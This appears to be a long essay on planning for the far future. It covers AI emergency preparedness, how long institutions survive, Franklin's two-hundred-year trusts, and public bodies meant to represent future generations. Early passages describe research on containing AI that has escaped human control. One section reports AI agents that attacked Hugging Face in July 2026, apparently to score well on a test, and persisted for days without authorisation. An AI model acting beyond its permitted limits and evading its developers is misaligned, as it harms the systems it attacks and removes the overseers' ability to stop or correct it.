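Planners disagree about how much to spend specifically on AI emergencies. Supporters of general resilience would rather pay for backups, trained responders and services that can run without computers, because these help against criminals, hostile states and storms as well as AI. Britain's experience with Covid supports this view. The public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, as its planners had focused mainly on influenza.

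The European think tank CFG was also worried about guessing wrong. In *AI Preparedness*, it proposes twenty policies meant to work whichever of five courses AI takes, from a plateau to systems that automate their own improvement, and warns against betting heavily on a single outcome.

Gruetzemacher (2026) argues for a plan specific to loss of control. He finds extensive research on preventing it but very little on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. His framework covers containing the system, neutralising the threat, and building infrastructure and institutions that reduce the damage. A general emergency service would struggle to contain the system or neutralise the threat, because its staff may not know where a model is running or who can switch it off. Backups are also of limited use against a capable system that keeps attacking.

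Both kinds of preparation mattered in July. Hugging Face found the break-in, revoked stolen credentials and warned the public before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI. Any company could use the same skills against human hackers. But only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. For most hospitals, utilities and local governments, general resilience is the better investment, because they don't control the models that might harm them. Developers and national governments also need people with the authority to stop a model, a current list of everywhere it is running, and direct contacts at other companies and in other countries. These measures cost little compared with national resilience, but they go out of date much sooner.

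## Which institutions have planned for centuries, and did they last?

A nuclear repository, an AI response team and a ban on interstellar missions all need organisations that outlive their founders. Famous survivors such as the Catholic Church are a poor guide to how often that happens, because hardly anyone remembers the organisations that failed. Suppose Europe had 10,000 institutions in 1520, each with a 1% chance of failing every year. About 66 would still exist 500 years later through luck alone, though people could credit each one's survival to its merits.

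### How long institutions usually last

Studies give a fairer picture when they count institutions that failed as well as those that lasted. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton) does this for constitutions, *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) for firms, and *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) for premodern states.

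| Institution | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| National constitutions | Independent states since 1789 | Only half last more than 19 years |
| Listed companies | 26,561 in North America, 1950–2009 | Half disappear within about 10 years |
| Premodern states | 324, from 2000 BC to AD 1800 | The risk of ending rises for 200 years, then levels off |

If 3.6% of surviving constitutions ended each year, half would be gone within 19 years and 2.6% would reach their hundredth year. That rate is somewhat lower than the 5.4% a year for arms treaties that have ended. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 constitutions, or 1.6%, had lasted 100 years, partly because many were still too young. Elkins and colleagues' *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) identifies ambitious leaders as a main threat to constitutions and finds that wars and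 other crises also destabilise them.

The average lifespan of constitutions differs greatly between regions. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, finds a mean of 43 years for 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America, but only 15 years for 289 in Latin America and the Caribbean. These means include constitutions still in force, so the final figures will be higher. Lifespans can also change within one country. Costa Rica's nine constitutions before the Second World War lasted 12 years on average, while its only post-war constitution has been in force for 76 years.

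The company figures overstate failure because Daepp and colleagues count a company as dead when it stops reporting sales. Of these deaths, 45% were mergers or acquisitions and only 8% were bankruptcies or liquidations. A merged company may go on making the same products under another name, but whether it keeps a promise to maintain something for a century depends on the new owner.

They also found that a listed company's risk of disappearing hardly changes with age. If every company had a constant annual hazard of about 10%, they calculate, 4,500 out of 100 million would last 100 years and none would last 200. But a 2008 Bank of Korea survey found more than 5,000 companies over 200 years old, more than half of them in Japan. The hazard clearly isn't the same for every company, and the oldest probably belong to a small group that was always much safer than the rest. *On the Mortality of Companies*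 examines 53 firms that were in Britain's FTSE 100 index in 1984 but not in 2021. They lasted between 13 and 259 years, and the longest-lived was a brewery.

States differ from both companies and people. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, whereas a state's risk stops rising after about two centuries, so a few states last for millennia. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, thinks droughts and other disasters often only trigger the collapse of a state that is already weak. A second data set of 291 societies gave similar results, according to the website Resilience. How long a state lasted also depends on what counts as its end. According to CSER, a Cambridge research centre, one version of the data treats a state as finished only after it has lost its independence for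 more than 25 years.

### Benjamin Franklin's two-hundred-year trusts

In 1785 a French mathematician, Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, mocked Benjamin Franklin's optimism with a story about a man who leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. DeLeon (1993), a newspaper columnist, recounts that Franklin, then 79, thanked Mathon de la Cour for the idea and said he would leave £1,000 each to Boston, his birthplace, and Philadelphia, where he had made his career, to grow for 200 years.

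*The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923) reprints the terms from Franklin's will. Each city would lend £15 to £60 at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship and could find two citizens to guarantee the loan. Borrowers would repay a tenth of the principal each year, which the managers would lend out again. After a hundred years, each city would spend about three quarters of the fund on public works and continue lending the rest. After two hundred years, the city would receive about a quarter of the total and its state the rest, to spend as they chose. Franklin admitted he had perhaps "too much flattered" himself "with a vain Fancy" that nothing would interrupt the plan.

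| | Franklin's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boston after 100 years | £131,000, or $638,000 | About $383,000 |
| Boston after 200 years | £4,061,000, or $19.8m | $4.65m |
| Philadelphia after 200 years | £4,061,000, or $19.8m | $2.26m |

Franklin assumed that Boston's fund would grow by almost 5% a year. By Vierling's calculation, it grew by 4.46% a year in its first century, and that small difference left it 40% short of Franklin's projection. After the payment for public works, $102,083 remained in January 1894. It reached $4.65m by mid-1991, which implies growth of 4.0% a year. In 1923 Vierling had projected $7.15m if the first century's rate continued and $2.87m at the 3.5% that life insurers assumed. Consumer prices rose roughly sixteenfold between 1894 and 1991, so the fund's buying power only about tripled, growing by 1.1% a year.

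Philadelphia's fund held $70,800 in 1887, compared with Boston's $327,799, according to Mental Floss' *How a 200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin Made Boston and Philadelphia*. The historian Bruce Yenawine told DeLeon that Boston had invested cautiously while Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, which he thought was closer to Franklin's wishes. Philadelphia's fund may even have grown faster than Boston's in the second century. If the city carried forward the fraction that Franklin specified, the fund grew by nearly 5% a year. In his dissertation, *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995), Yenawine criticises both cities for failing to keep the money continuously on loan. He puts the two funds' combined value in 1991 at $6.5m, against the $36m Franklin had forecast.

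Franklin's plan depended on apprenticeships, which declined as factories replaced small workshops. Boston made its last loan to a married apprentice in about 1886, and the fund's managers put the money into policies with a life insurance company. They then had trouble spending the first century's share. Franklin's heirs sued unsuccessfully in 1891, and Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* dates the payment of $329,300 to January 1894. In 1903 a court ruled that the city's aldermen had no right to manage the fund, because the will named the selectmen, an office that disappeared when Boston became a city in 1822. The court appointed new managers. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie matched the money, and a trade school opened in 1908.

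Later politicians tried to spend the rest early. In 1958, when the space race had made Americans anxious about a shortage of technicians, the Massachusetts legislature voted to end the trust and give the money to the school. The state's highest court blocked the plan, ruling that Franklin had also wanted to make a gift after two hundred years, so the trust still had a purpose even if nobody qualified for a loan. The court also rejected a 1977 bill that would have promised the money to Boston University. Meanwhile, the managers found new borrowers, and more than 7,000 medical students received loans between 1960 and 1990.

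When the trust expired in June 1991, the school claimed the money under the 1958 law. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993) that this law had been without force since 1960 and that the city and state should decide what to do with the money. The school's 300 students were mostly poor, and Nealon (1993) reported that it had been counting on the money to stay solvent. The school still received about $4.5m in 1994, after the legislature passed a law in its favour.

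Philadelphia's share of Benjamin Franklin's bequest, about $520,000, went to vocational education after a committee considered more than 270 written proposals, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Franklin fund to go to city students* (1990) reported. The mayor had suggested a party starring Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. Pennsylvania divided its share. A science museum received $850,000, according to The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story*, and Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?* describes payments to community foundations across the state.

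### Is it better to give later?

The economist Philip Trammell argues that many philanthropists should invest their money and give it away much later. Most people would rather have a benefit now than in the future, so borrowers have to pay lenders interest. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live can earn that interest without giving up anything she values. Other donors are less patient and will spend on today's problems anyway, which makes it more useful for her to save. In 2021 the charity Founders Pledge started a fund based on this idea.

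The argument depends on money growing faster than good works become more expensive. It also has to survive expropriation, in which a government or court takes the money, and value drift, in which later managers spend it on things the donor wouldn't have wanted. Let *r* be the yearly return after inflation, *c* the yearly rise in the real cost of doing a given amount of good, and *h* the annual hazard of losing the money in either way. Waiting *T* years then multiplies the expected good by

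((1 + *r*)(1 − *h*)/(1 + *c*))^*T*

Suppose *c* is 1% and *h* is 0.5%. At a 5% return, waiting a century makes the gift about 30 times as effective. At the 1.1% return Boston achieved in its second century, waiting that long makes the gift a third less effective. Trammell can reasonably reply that a modern donor could buy shares worldwide, which have historically returned far more than Boston's cautious policies and loans. But a donor can't be sure her successors will take that risk, especially if a court can hold them responsible for losses.

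Franklin's trusts are encouraging evidence that long-term funds can survive attempts at expropriation. His heirs and the legislature all failed to take Boston's money early because the courts upheld his will. Jonathan Holdeen's trusts did worse. Inspired by Franklin, he put $2.8m into trusts in 1936, some of which were meant to grow for up to a thousand years, but courts made them pay out their income every year. American law also requires most private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets annually, so a donor who wants to save for the long term has to use another kind of fund.

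Value drift was more common but fairly mild. Franklin had meant to help struggling craftsmen, but lending to medical students still helped young people begin their careers. A fund that allows no drift may be worse. Boston's court would not release the money in 1960 even though the original loans had stopped, and a fund with a fixed date could be just as unable to spend its money in an emergency. Toby Ord forecasts a 90% chance that transformative AI will arrive before a fund started today is a hundred years old, so its managers should have the authority to spend early if its purpose is at stake.

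Two trusts that became famous for lasting don't show how often such trusts fail. They also did some of their good along the way, through loans and a school, so they aren't evidence of what would happen if a donor locked the money away.

### The Long Now Foundation's clock

The computer engineer Danny Hillis, the writer Stewart Brand and others founded the Long Now Foundation in 1996 to encourage people to think about the next 10,000 years. Its best-known project is a mechanical clock about 150 metres tall inside a mountain in west Texas. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the land and has put $42m into the clock.

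Hillis designed the clock so that people with Bronze Age technology could maintain it and work out how it runs by looking at it. Temperature changes between day and night power its timekeeping, and sunlight at noon corrects any error. The clock can run for long periods without attention, but it updates the displayed date only when a visitor winds it. Workers began installing it in 2018, and the foundation has long declined to set an opening date.

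Most of the foundation's other projects concern knowledge. Its Rosetta Disk stores microscopic pages about more than 1,500 languages on a small piece of nickel. Its Long Bets website records public wagers about the future, including one Warren Buffett won by predicting that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years. The foundation has no policy programme for the next ten millennia. The clock is mainly meant to change how people think, and there is little evidence yet on whether it changes their decisions.

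We can learn almost nothing about the foundation's chance of lasting 10,000 years from its first thirty, since even an organisation with a 1% chance of failing each year would probably have survived that long. To have an even chance of reaching 10,000 years, the foundation would need a yearly chance of failing of about one in 14,400. It is easier to imagine the clock lasting 10,000 years than the foundation, which is a good reason to make the clock easy for strangers to repair.

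### A hundred-year study and a nineteen-year institute

Stanford University announced its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, in December 2014. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, and his wife Mary endowed it with a gift of undisclosed size. A standing committee oversees the study and chooses a new panel of experts every five years to report on the state of AI and its effects on society. Panels reported in 2016 and 2021, so the third report is due in 2026.

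The 2016 report forecast life in a typical North American city in 2030. It predicted that self-driving transport would soon be commonplace, which was too optimistic, although driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. It described AI mostly as a collection of specialised tools, each needing years of separate work. That description is now outdated, since a single language model can tutor a pupil and write software. It also called machines with lasting goals of their own unlikely in the near future. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 don't clearly refute this, because they seem to have been trying to do well on a test. But they persisted for days in ways their developer hadn't authorised, which few readers in 2016 would have expected so soon.

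Regular panels let the study correct such mistakes, but five years between reports can make it too slow to advise on current AI, even if it has enough money to last a century. OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after the 2021 report and nearly four years before the next scheduled update.

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including existential risk. It closed in April 2024, after 19 years. According to the institute, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

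AI100 has a better chance of lasting because it has its own endowment and needs a panel only once every five years. The Future of Humanity Institute arguably achieved more in its short life. Ord wrote *The Precipice* there, and its AI governance researchers left in 2021 to form an independent organisation that outlived it. Someone founding an institute to benefit the distant future might therefore do better to train people and let them leave than to focus on keeping the institute open.

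### Did the oldest survivors follow a plan?

The Ise shrine in Japan comes closest to following a plan that spans centuries. Carpenters have rebuilt its main buildings to the same design about every 20 years since 690, and completed the 62nd rebuilding in 2013. A carpenter can learn the work as a young assistant at one rebuilding and lead it at the next. The shrine also has a 200-year plan, begun in 1923, to grow enough cypress to supply its own timber. Its forests provided more than a fifth of the wood for the 2013 rebuilding.

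Even so, civil wars stopped the rebuilding of Ise's inner shrine for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. After Japan's defeat in 1945 the government stopped paying, so the shrine postponed the 1949 rebuilding to 1953 and paid for it with private donations. The design survived because people were willing to rebuild late and find new sources of money.

The Catholic Church has lasted longer without any dated plan. It has kept its central beliefs and a way of choosing leaders but changed much else. It lost most of its territory in 1859–60 and Rome in 1870, and continued without them. At the Second Vatican Council, from 1962 to 1965, bishops allowed Mass in local languages and endorsed religious freedom, which earlier popes had condemned.

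Universities have revised their aims even more. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions from before 1520 that survived in recognisable form with unbroken histories, and 70 of them were universities. Luck alone doesn't explain why so many of the survivors were of one kind. Oxford trained clergy for centuries and required its students to accept Anglican doctrine until the nineteenth century. It now teaches computer science to people of any religion. A university can replace its subjects one at a time while still awarding degrees, which probably makes it easier to adapt than a trust for married apprentices.

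Constitutions also tend to last longer if people can amend them, if they contain enough detail, and if many groups helped make them, according to Elkins and colleagues. The American constitution is an exception, since it is very hard to amend but has lasted since 1789. Some premodern societies that came through crises lasted much longer but "had to reinvent themselves in the process", according to a researcher on the team that studied ageing states, quoted by the University of Exeter.

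Part of this pattern comes from how people define survival. Historians may treat a state that changes its rulers and laws as the same state if it keeps its name, and as a new one if it doesn't. A founder who cares about a purpose needs that purpose to survive, not just the name. Franklin's managers could drop the rule about marriage and still help young people start work, but they would have abandoned his purpose if they had spent everything on a party. Philadelphia's judge asked a committee to meet about every ten years and check whether the fund still does what Franklin, who died in 1790, intended. Whether this works will depend on how later members interpret his intentions.

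## Can governments be made to plan for later generations?

Courts protected Franklin's trust in Boston from politicians who wanted to spend its money early. Most long-term public plans have no such protection, so they last only while politicians have reasons to keep them. Politicians face an election every few years, and most of the people a century-long plan would help haven't been born yet and can't vote.

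In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill describe several causes of political short-termism. Officials know little about the distant future, and they care most about themselves and people they know. Institutions also push them to focus on the near term. Even a minister who cared deeply about the year 2200 would have to win the next election, answer the day's news and defend a budget whose official forecasts stop after a few years.

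Governments also struggle to make believable promises. Suppose a flood barrier costs £100m now and would prevent £300m of damage, but there is a 70% chance that the next government abandons it half-built. The expected benefit is only £90m, so a taxpayer who cares about later generations could reasonably oppose it.

### Why voters reward relief but not preparation

Preparation has a further political disadvantage because nobody sees the disaster it prevents. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward preparation anyway. They compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

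Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When this spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over three years, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, although the researchers estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage during the next four-year election cycle and $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent about sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness.

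By their estimates, $27,000 of relief won the president's party one extra vote. A president who moved that sum into preparedness would lose a vote but prevent about $400,000 of damage. This calculation uses averages, though, and the next project may be worth less than those already built, because governments tend to do the most urgent ones first.

The study's results suggest that voters may value money they receive more than public works, rather than being short-sighted as its title implies. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. They also ignored relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, and rewarded only payments that went directly to individuals. Governments could respond by paying households to protect their own homes, but the study's estimate for direct preparedness payments is too imprecise to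 show whether voters would reward them.

Lack of information may matter too. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in which people opposed preparedness because they did not know or misunderstood its advantages over relief, not because they lacked experience with disasters. If so, a public body that explains those advantages could change what politicians find worthwhile.

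### Public bodies that speak for the future

Several countries have created such bodies, with very different powers.

| Body | Powers | What happened to it | Decision it may have changed | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | MPs respond to the government's report on the future and study new technology | Began in 1993, permanent since 2000 | No clear case | Questioned a language model at a hearing in 2021 |
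| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Advises and reviews public bodies, which must respond | In place since 2016 | Rejection of a motorway in 2019 | No major work found |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Could demand information and comment on bills, which could delay them | Lasted from 2001 to 2006 | No clear case | None found |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Could investigate complaints and take part in court cases | Separate office from 2008, reduced to a deputy's post in 2012 | Defeat of a bill on wells in 2018 | None found |
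| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Advises the civil service | In place since 2009 | No clear case | Includes AI in its foresight work |

The Welsh case is the best known. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1bn, although a planning inspector had supported it. Sophie Howe, the future generations commissioner, had campaigned against the road. Drakeford cited its cost and the damage it would do to the environment, so he might have rejected it without her campaign.

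Hungary's ombudsman for future generations lost much of his independence in 2012, when a new constitution took effect and his office became part of the general human rights ombudsman's office. The ombudsman still had some influence. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a bill he had criticised that would have let people drill wells without a permit. But Hungary's president, not the ombudsman, took the bill to the court.

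John and MacAskill conclude from Israel and Hungary that strong offices are at present "too partisan to survive an election cycle", and that reformers should begin with advisory ones. Two cases are weak evidence for that conclusion. Israel's commissioner could slow a bill down but had no formal veto, and the parliament let the office lapse anyway. Weak bodies can also be closed. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it, and abolished it in 1995.

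Some of the best evidence that such institutions are useful comes from that American office. It produced about 750 studies, and in a 1990 survey 91% of congressional staff called its reports useful or very useful. According to an analysis that John and MacAskill cite, its work on synthetic fuels helped to save about $60bn. They also credit Singapore's centre with making officials more alert to unlikely disasters. But the centre has never faced a change of ruling party, so it may have survived more because of Singapore's politics than because of its design.

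The founder of an office for future generations may have to give it less influence so that it survives longer. Suppose a strong office prevents one serious mistake a year but lasts only five years, while a weak one prevents a mistake every four years and lasts thirty. The weak office prevents 7.5 mistakes and the strong one five. If the weak office prevented one every ten years, it would prevent only three. Nobody has good figures for real offices, because ministers who drop a bad idea seldom say who changed their minds.

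### Asking people to speak for the unborn

A Japanese research programme called Future Design tries to change how people reason before they decide. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues ran its best-known experiment with students at Kochi University of Technology (*Negotiating with the future*, 2016). They analysed the choices of 180 students in 60 groups of three. The groups formed 12 chains of five, with each group in a chain standing for one generation.

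Each group of students had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and decide how to share the one it chose. The first group could take ¥3,600 or ¥2,700. If it took the larger sum, both sums offered to the next group fell by ¥900. If it took the smaller sum, the sustainable option, the next group had the same choice. Five successive groups that always took the smaller sum would receive ¥13,500 in total, whereas five that always took the larger would receive ¥9,000, and the fifth would get nothing. Choosing the sustainable option cost each student an average of ¥300. Every student also received a fixed ¥900 for taking part.

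In 35 of the groups, the researchers told one member to negotiate on behalf of the groups that came later. That person's pay still depended on the group's own choice. The sustainable option won in 21 of these groups (60%), compared with 7 of the 25 ordinary groups (28%). The representatives also seem to have persuaded others, since 54% of their fellow members ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of the students in ordinary groups.

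A questionnaire measured how much each student cared about other people's outcomes. Representatives made the most difference in groups where at least one member had scored low. These groups chose sustainably in 13 of 21 cases with a representative and in none of nine without one. When all three members were inclined to help others, groups chose sustainably in 8 of 14 cases with a representative and 7 of 16 without, which is too small a difference to mean much.

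The sample is smaller than it looks, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. There were only 12 separate chains, seven with representatives and five without. The advantage also disappeared in the last round:

| Position in the chain | Sustainable choices with a representative | Sustainable choices without one |
|---|---|---|
| First four groups | 19 of 28 | 4 of 20 |
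| Fifth group | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |

The students didn't know which round was the last, so this may be chance. It could also mean that the effect weakens after several generations, and longer chains would help settle which. Kamijo and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Japanese students may have done what they thought their professors wanted, and they could see the later participants in the waiting room, which isn't possible with people who will live in 2150.

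Researchers have since taken the method to Japanese towns, where they ask some residents to plan as imaginary people of the future and others to plan as themselves. In Yahaba, in northern Japan, the first group imagined living in 2060. According to the Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design*, residents who had played the future role said six months later that they had been able to reconcile the interests of both generations. This suggests that the experience can have a lasting effect on ordinary adults discussing real local problems. But the evidence is self-reported, and doesn't show that Yahaba spent its money differently.

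The programme's long-term goal is to give imaginary future people a place in politics, for instance through a "Ministry of the Future". Ministers could start smaller by asking one official in every major budget meeting to argue for the people of 2060, then comparing the decisions with those of similar meetings without one.

### What the UN, the EU and China have done

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) at a summit in New York. It was the first agreement between governments to formally recognise the interests of people not yet born. The leaders promised to use more foresight and to assess how policies would affect later generations, but set no penalty for failing to do so. The declaration mentions the risks of emerging technologies without naming AI.

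Follow-up to the declaration has been limited. Governments took note of the Secretary-General's proposal for a special envoy for future generations without committing to it. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025. The UN's progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" and attributes this to the organisation's reforms and finances. The UN has planned a network of staff responsible for future generations across its agencies, and Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a group of supportive countries. Governments will review the declaration in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028.

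The European Union moved faster, with the European Commission adopting its first strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026, eighteen months after the UN summit. The strategy adds a "Youth Check", which screens major proposals for their effects on young people, to the Commission's formal rules for making policy. Calea Europeană's *Prima strategie a UE privind echitatea intergenrațională* reports that the strategy also lists AI among the long-term changes that affect present and future generations.

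But the strategy isn't binding, as Euronews' *European Commission presents intergenerational fairness strategy* (2026) points out. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, complains in *Europe's first intergenerational fairness strategy falls short on action* (2026) that it isn't concrete enough. In October the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, asked for more. Its *Measuring and embedding intergenerational fairness in EU policymaking* (2026) calls for fairness between generations to become measurable in every EU policy.

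The European Commission has begun to measure intergenerational fairness. The Joint Research Centre's *New JRC tool tracks European policies for the well-being of future generations* (2026) presented an Intergenerational Fairness Index in November. A month earlier, the Commission launched a pledge that anyone can sign. The Brussels Times' *EU launches new pledge to address intergenerational fairness, future inequality* (2026) reports that the pledge's examples of local action include better access to sports facilities. The Commission will report on its progress in early 2028, in time for the UN review.

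Much of this work concerns fairness between people who are already alive. The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* aims to share benefits and responsibilities "fairly across age groups". Young people are a reasonable stand-in for people living over the next sixty or seventy years, since many of them will still be alive, but a poor one for people living in 2300. For example, a policy that gave today's twenty-year-olds cheap housing but left nuclear waste in flimsy containers could pass a youth check.

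China's leaders, who don't have to win competitive elections, set goals decades ahead. The Communist Party wants to have largely built a "modern socialist country" by 2035 and to finish it by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Five-year plans set nearer targets, much as carbon budgets do in Britain. The fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030. Under a separate plan from 2017, China aims to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

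This continuity helps with railways and power grids, which take decades to build, but it can also prolong mistakes. China kept its one-child policy from about 1980 to 2015, long after its birth rate had fallen too low to replace the population. Allowing more children has not brought the rate back up. Local officials also had short-term incentives, because for years their promotion depended partly on rapid economic growth. Governments without elections can therefore still be short-sighted, and their citizens lack one of the main ways to get rid of leaders who plan badly.

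### John and MacAskill's four reforms

John and MacAskill would keep elections and add institutions to counteract their effects. They think governments could adopt their first three proposals now, but they describe the fourth as speculative.

| Proposal | How it would work | Power over legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutes | Independent staff report on long-term trends and the effects of policies | Could require legislators to read and answer reports |
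| Futures assemblies | Randomly chosen citizens advise on behalf of later generations | Advice only |
| Posterity impact statements | Legislators publish the long-term effects of a bill and plans to reduce any harm | Embarrassment, or a financial penalty |
| A second chamber for the future | Members consider only the interests of later generations | Veto |

A futures assembly would have 50 to 250 members, drawn by lot, who would serve for about two years on a salary close to a legislator's. A larger assembly is less likely to leave out a small group. A group making up 5% of the population has an 8% chance of having no member in an assembly of 50, and a 0.6% chance in an assembly of 100.

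No country had tried a permanent assembly of this kind when John and MacAskill wrote, but temporary ones have had some influence. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly led to the referendum that ended the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and it helped shape the national climate plan. Those questions affected people who could vote on them, so the Kochi experiment is more relevant to whether members would speak up for people who don't exist yet. Its results are encouraging but modest.

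Many governments already require studies of how a project will affect the environment. John and MacAskill would require similar impact statements for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. They would set no time limit on the effects considered and would not discount later effects out of impatience. In a stricter version, legislators would pay an insurance premium to cover the harm they expected a bill to cause.

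An assessment with no time limit requires forecasts that nobody can make. A transport department could fill a hundred pages with guesses about traffic in 2300, and opponents of a new road could demand another hundred to delay it. The requirement would be more useful if it focused on effects that later generations couldn't reverse. A bill in Britain's House of Lords proposed a more manageable rule, to look at least 25 years ahead or explain publicly why no assessment was needed, but it did not become law.

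Members of the proposed second chamber would also be chosen by lot, some from among experts. To give them a reason to look ahead, the state would set their pensions decades later, according to how well their decisions had turned out. In one version, a later chamber would judge its predecessors, knowing that its successors would judge it too. John and MacAskill hope this chain would make every chamber consider the very long term.

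A chamber that sets its predecessors' pensions could just as easily award them in full, in the hope of receiving the same. If officials measured performance against fixed targets instead, members would have an incentive to choose easy ones. A veto is also biased toward inaction, because it can stop a harmful bill but can't make the other chamber build a reservoir or prepare for a pandemic. Later generations may suffer as much from such failures to act as from harmful laws.

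John and MacAskill also want research on longer election cycles, taxes on long-run harms, and extra votes for parents to cast on their children's behalf. The extra votes would at least represent people who already exist, but parents might use them to support cheaper childcare, which would help their children without doing much for people living in 2150.

### Does the earth belong to the living?

Thomas Jefferson made the classic argument against binding later generations in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but do not own it outright. From mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and he concluded that every law, constitution and public debt should expire after that period. This is also roughly the median lifespan of national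 constitutions.

Madison replied that the living also inherit benefits. If one generation borrows to win its independence or improve the land, the next can fairly help repay the debt. He also feared that laws with a fixed expiry date would make property insecure and cause a fierce struggle whenever the date approached. He thought that people who could repeal a law and chose not to had in effect consented to it.

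This last reply works only if repeal is realistic. Parliament can repeal Britain's climate law by an ordinary vote, so the law barely restricts later voters. Tonn's thousand-year programme, under which new governments could not reverse long-term policies, is much harder to defend. An AI system that enforced its founders' constitution forever would be worse still, since later people might have no way to change it.

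Jefferson's principle also supports a good deal of long-term planning. Someone with a usufruct may pick an orchard's fruit but not cut down its trees. People in 2300 could easily repeal our laws, but they couldn't bring back an extinct species or quickly lower sea levels. If each generation has an equal right to the earth, it has a duty not to use up what later ones will need. Jefferson objected to public debt on much the same grounds, because it lets the living spend money that others must repay.

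The research institutes, assemblies and impact statements that John and MacAskill propose bind nobody in the future. Their proposed second chamber wouldn't bind later generations much either, since those generations could abolish it. It would mainly restrict voters alive today, which raises a different objection.

### Who chose the guardians?

Unborn people can't choose, correct or dismiss a guardian who speaks for them. The guardian will have to guess what they want, and people who care equally about the future disagree about that. One guardian might oppose government borrowing because later taxpayers will have to repay it, while another might support it because those taxpayers will inherit the railways it pays for. If either could overrule an elected parliament, she could impose her own politics in the name of future generations.

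Defenders reply that democracies already give unelected judges and central bankers a great deal of power, partly to protect long-term goals from short-term pressure. They add that excluding everyone born later isn't very democratic either, since today's decisions affect them so heavily. A parliament that creates a guardian can also remove one, as Israel's did.

The comparison between a guardian for future generations and a central bank is weaker than it seems, because the guardian would be harder to hold to account. Politicians can see within a few years whether a central bank has missed its inflation target, but nobody will know for decades whether a guardian correctly judged the interests of people living in 2150. A guardian with a broad duty to the future would also have to make up many of her own rules, while judges mostly apply rules that elected people wrote.

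John and MacAskill answer that choosing members by lot would produce a chamber whose members resemble the population and owe nothing to parties or donors. A constitution would protect the basic rights of present and future people, and neither chamber could pass a law alone. Those safeguards would reduce the risk of capture by one party. But voters still couldn't remove members whose veto they disliked, and randomly chosen citizens have no special knowledge of what future people will want.

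The charge has little force against bodies that only advise. A commissioner who publishes evidence gives voters more to judge by, and ministers can ignore her if they are willing to explain why. A limited power to delay is harder to classify, but Britain has a precedent in the unelected House of Lords, which can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them for good. A guardian with a similar power could use it on bills that would do irreversible harm, such as one that allowed unsafe waste storage. Parliament could still pass the bill a year later, after ministers had defended it in public.
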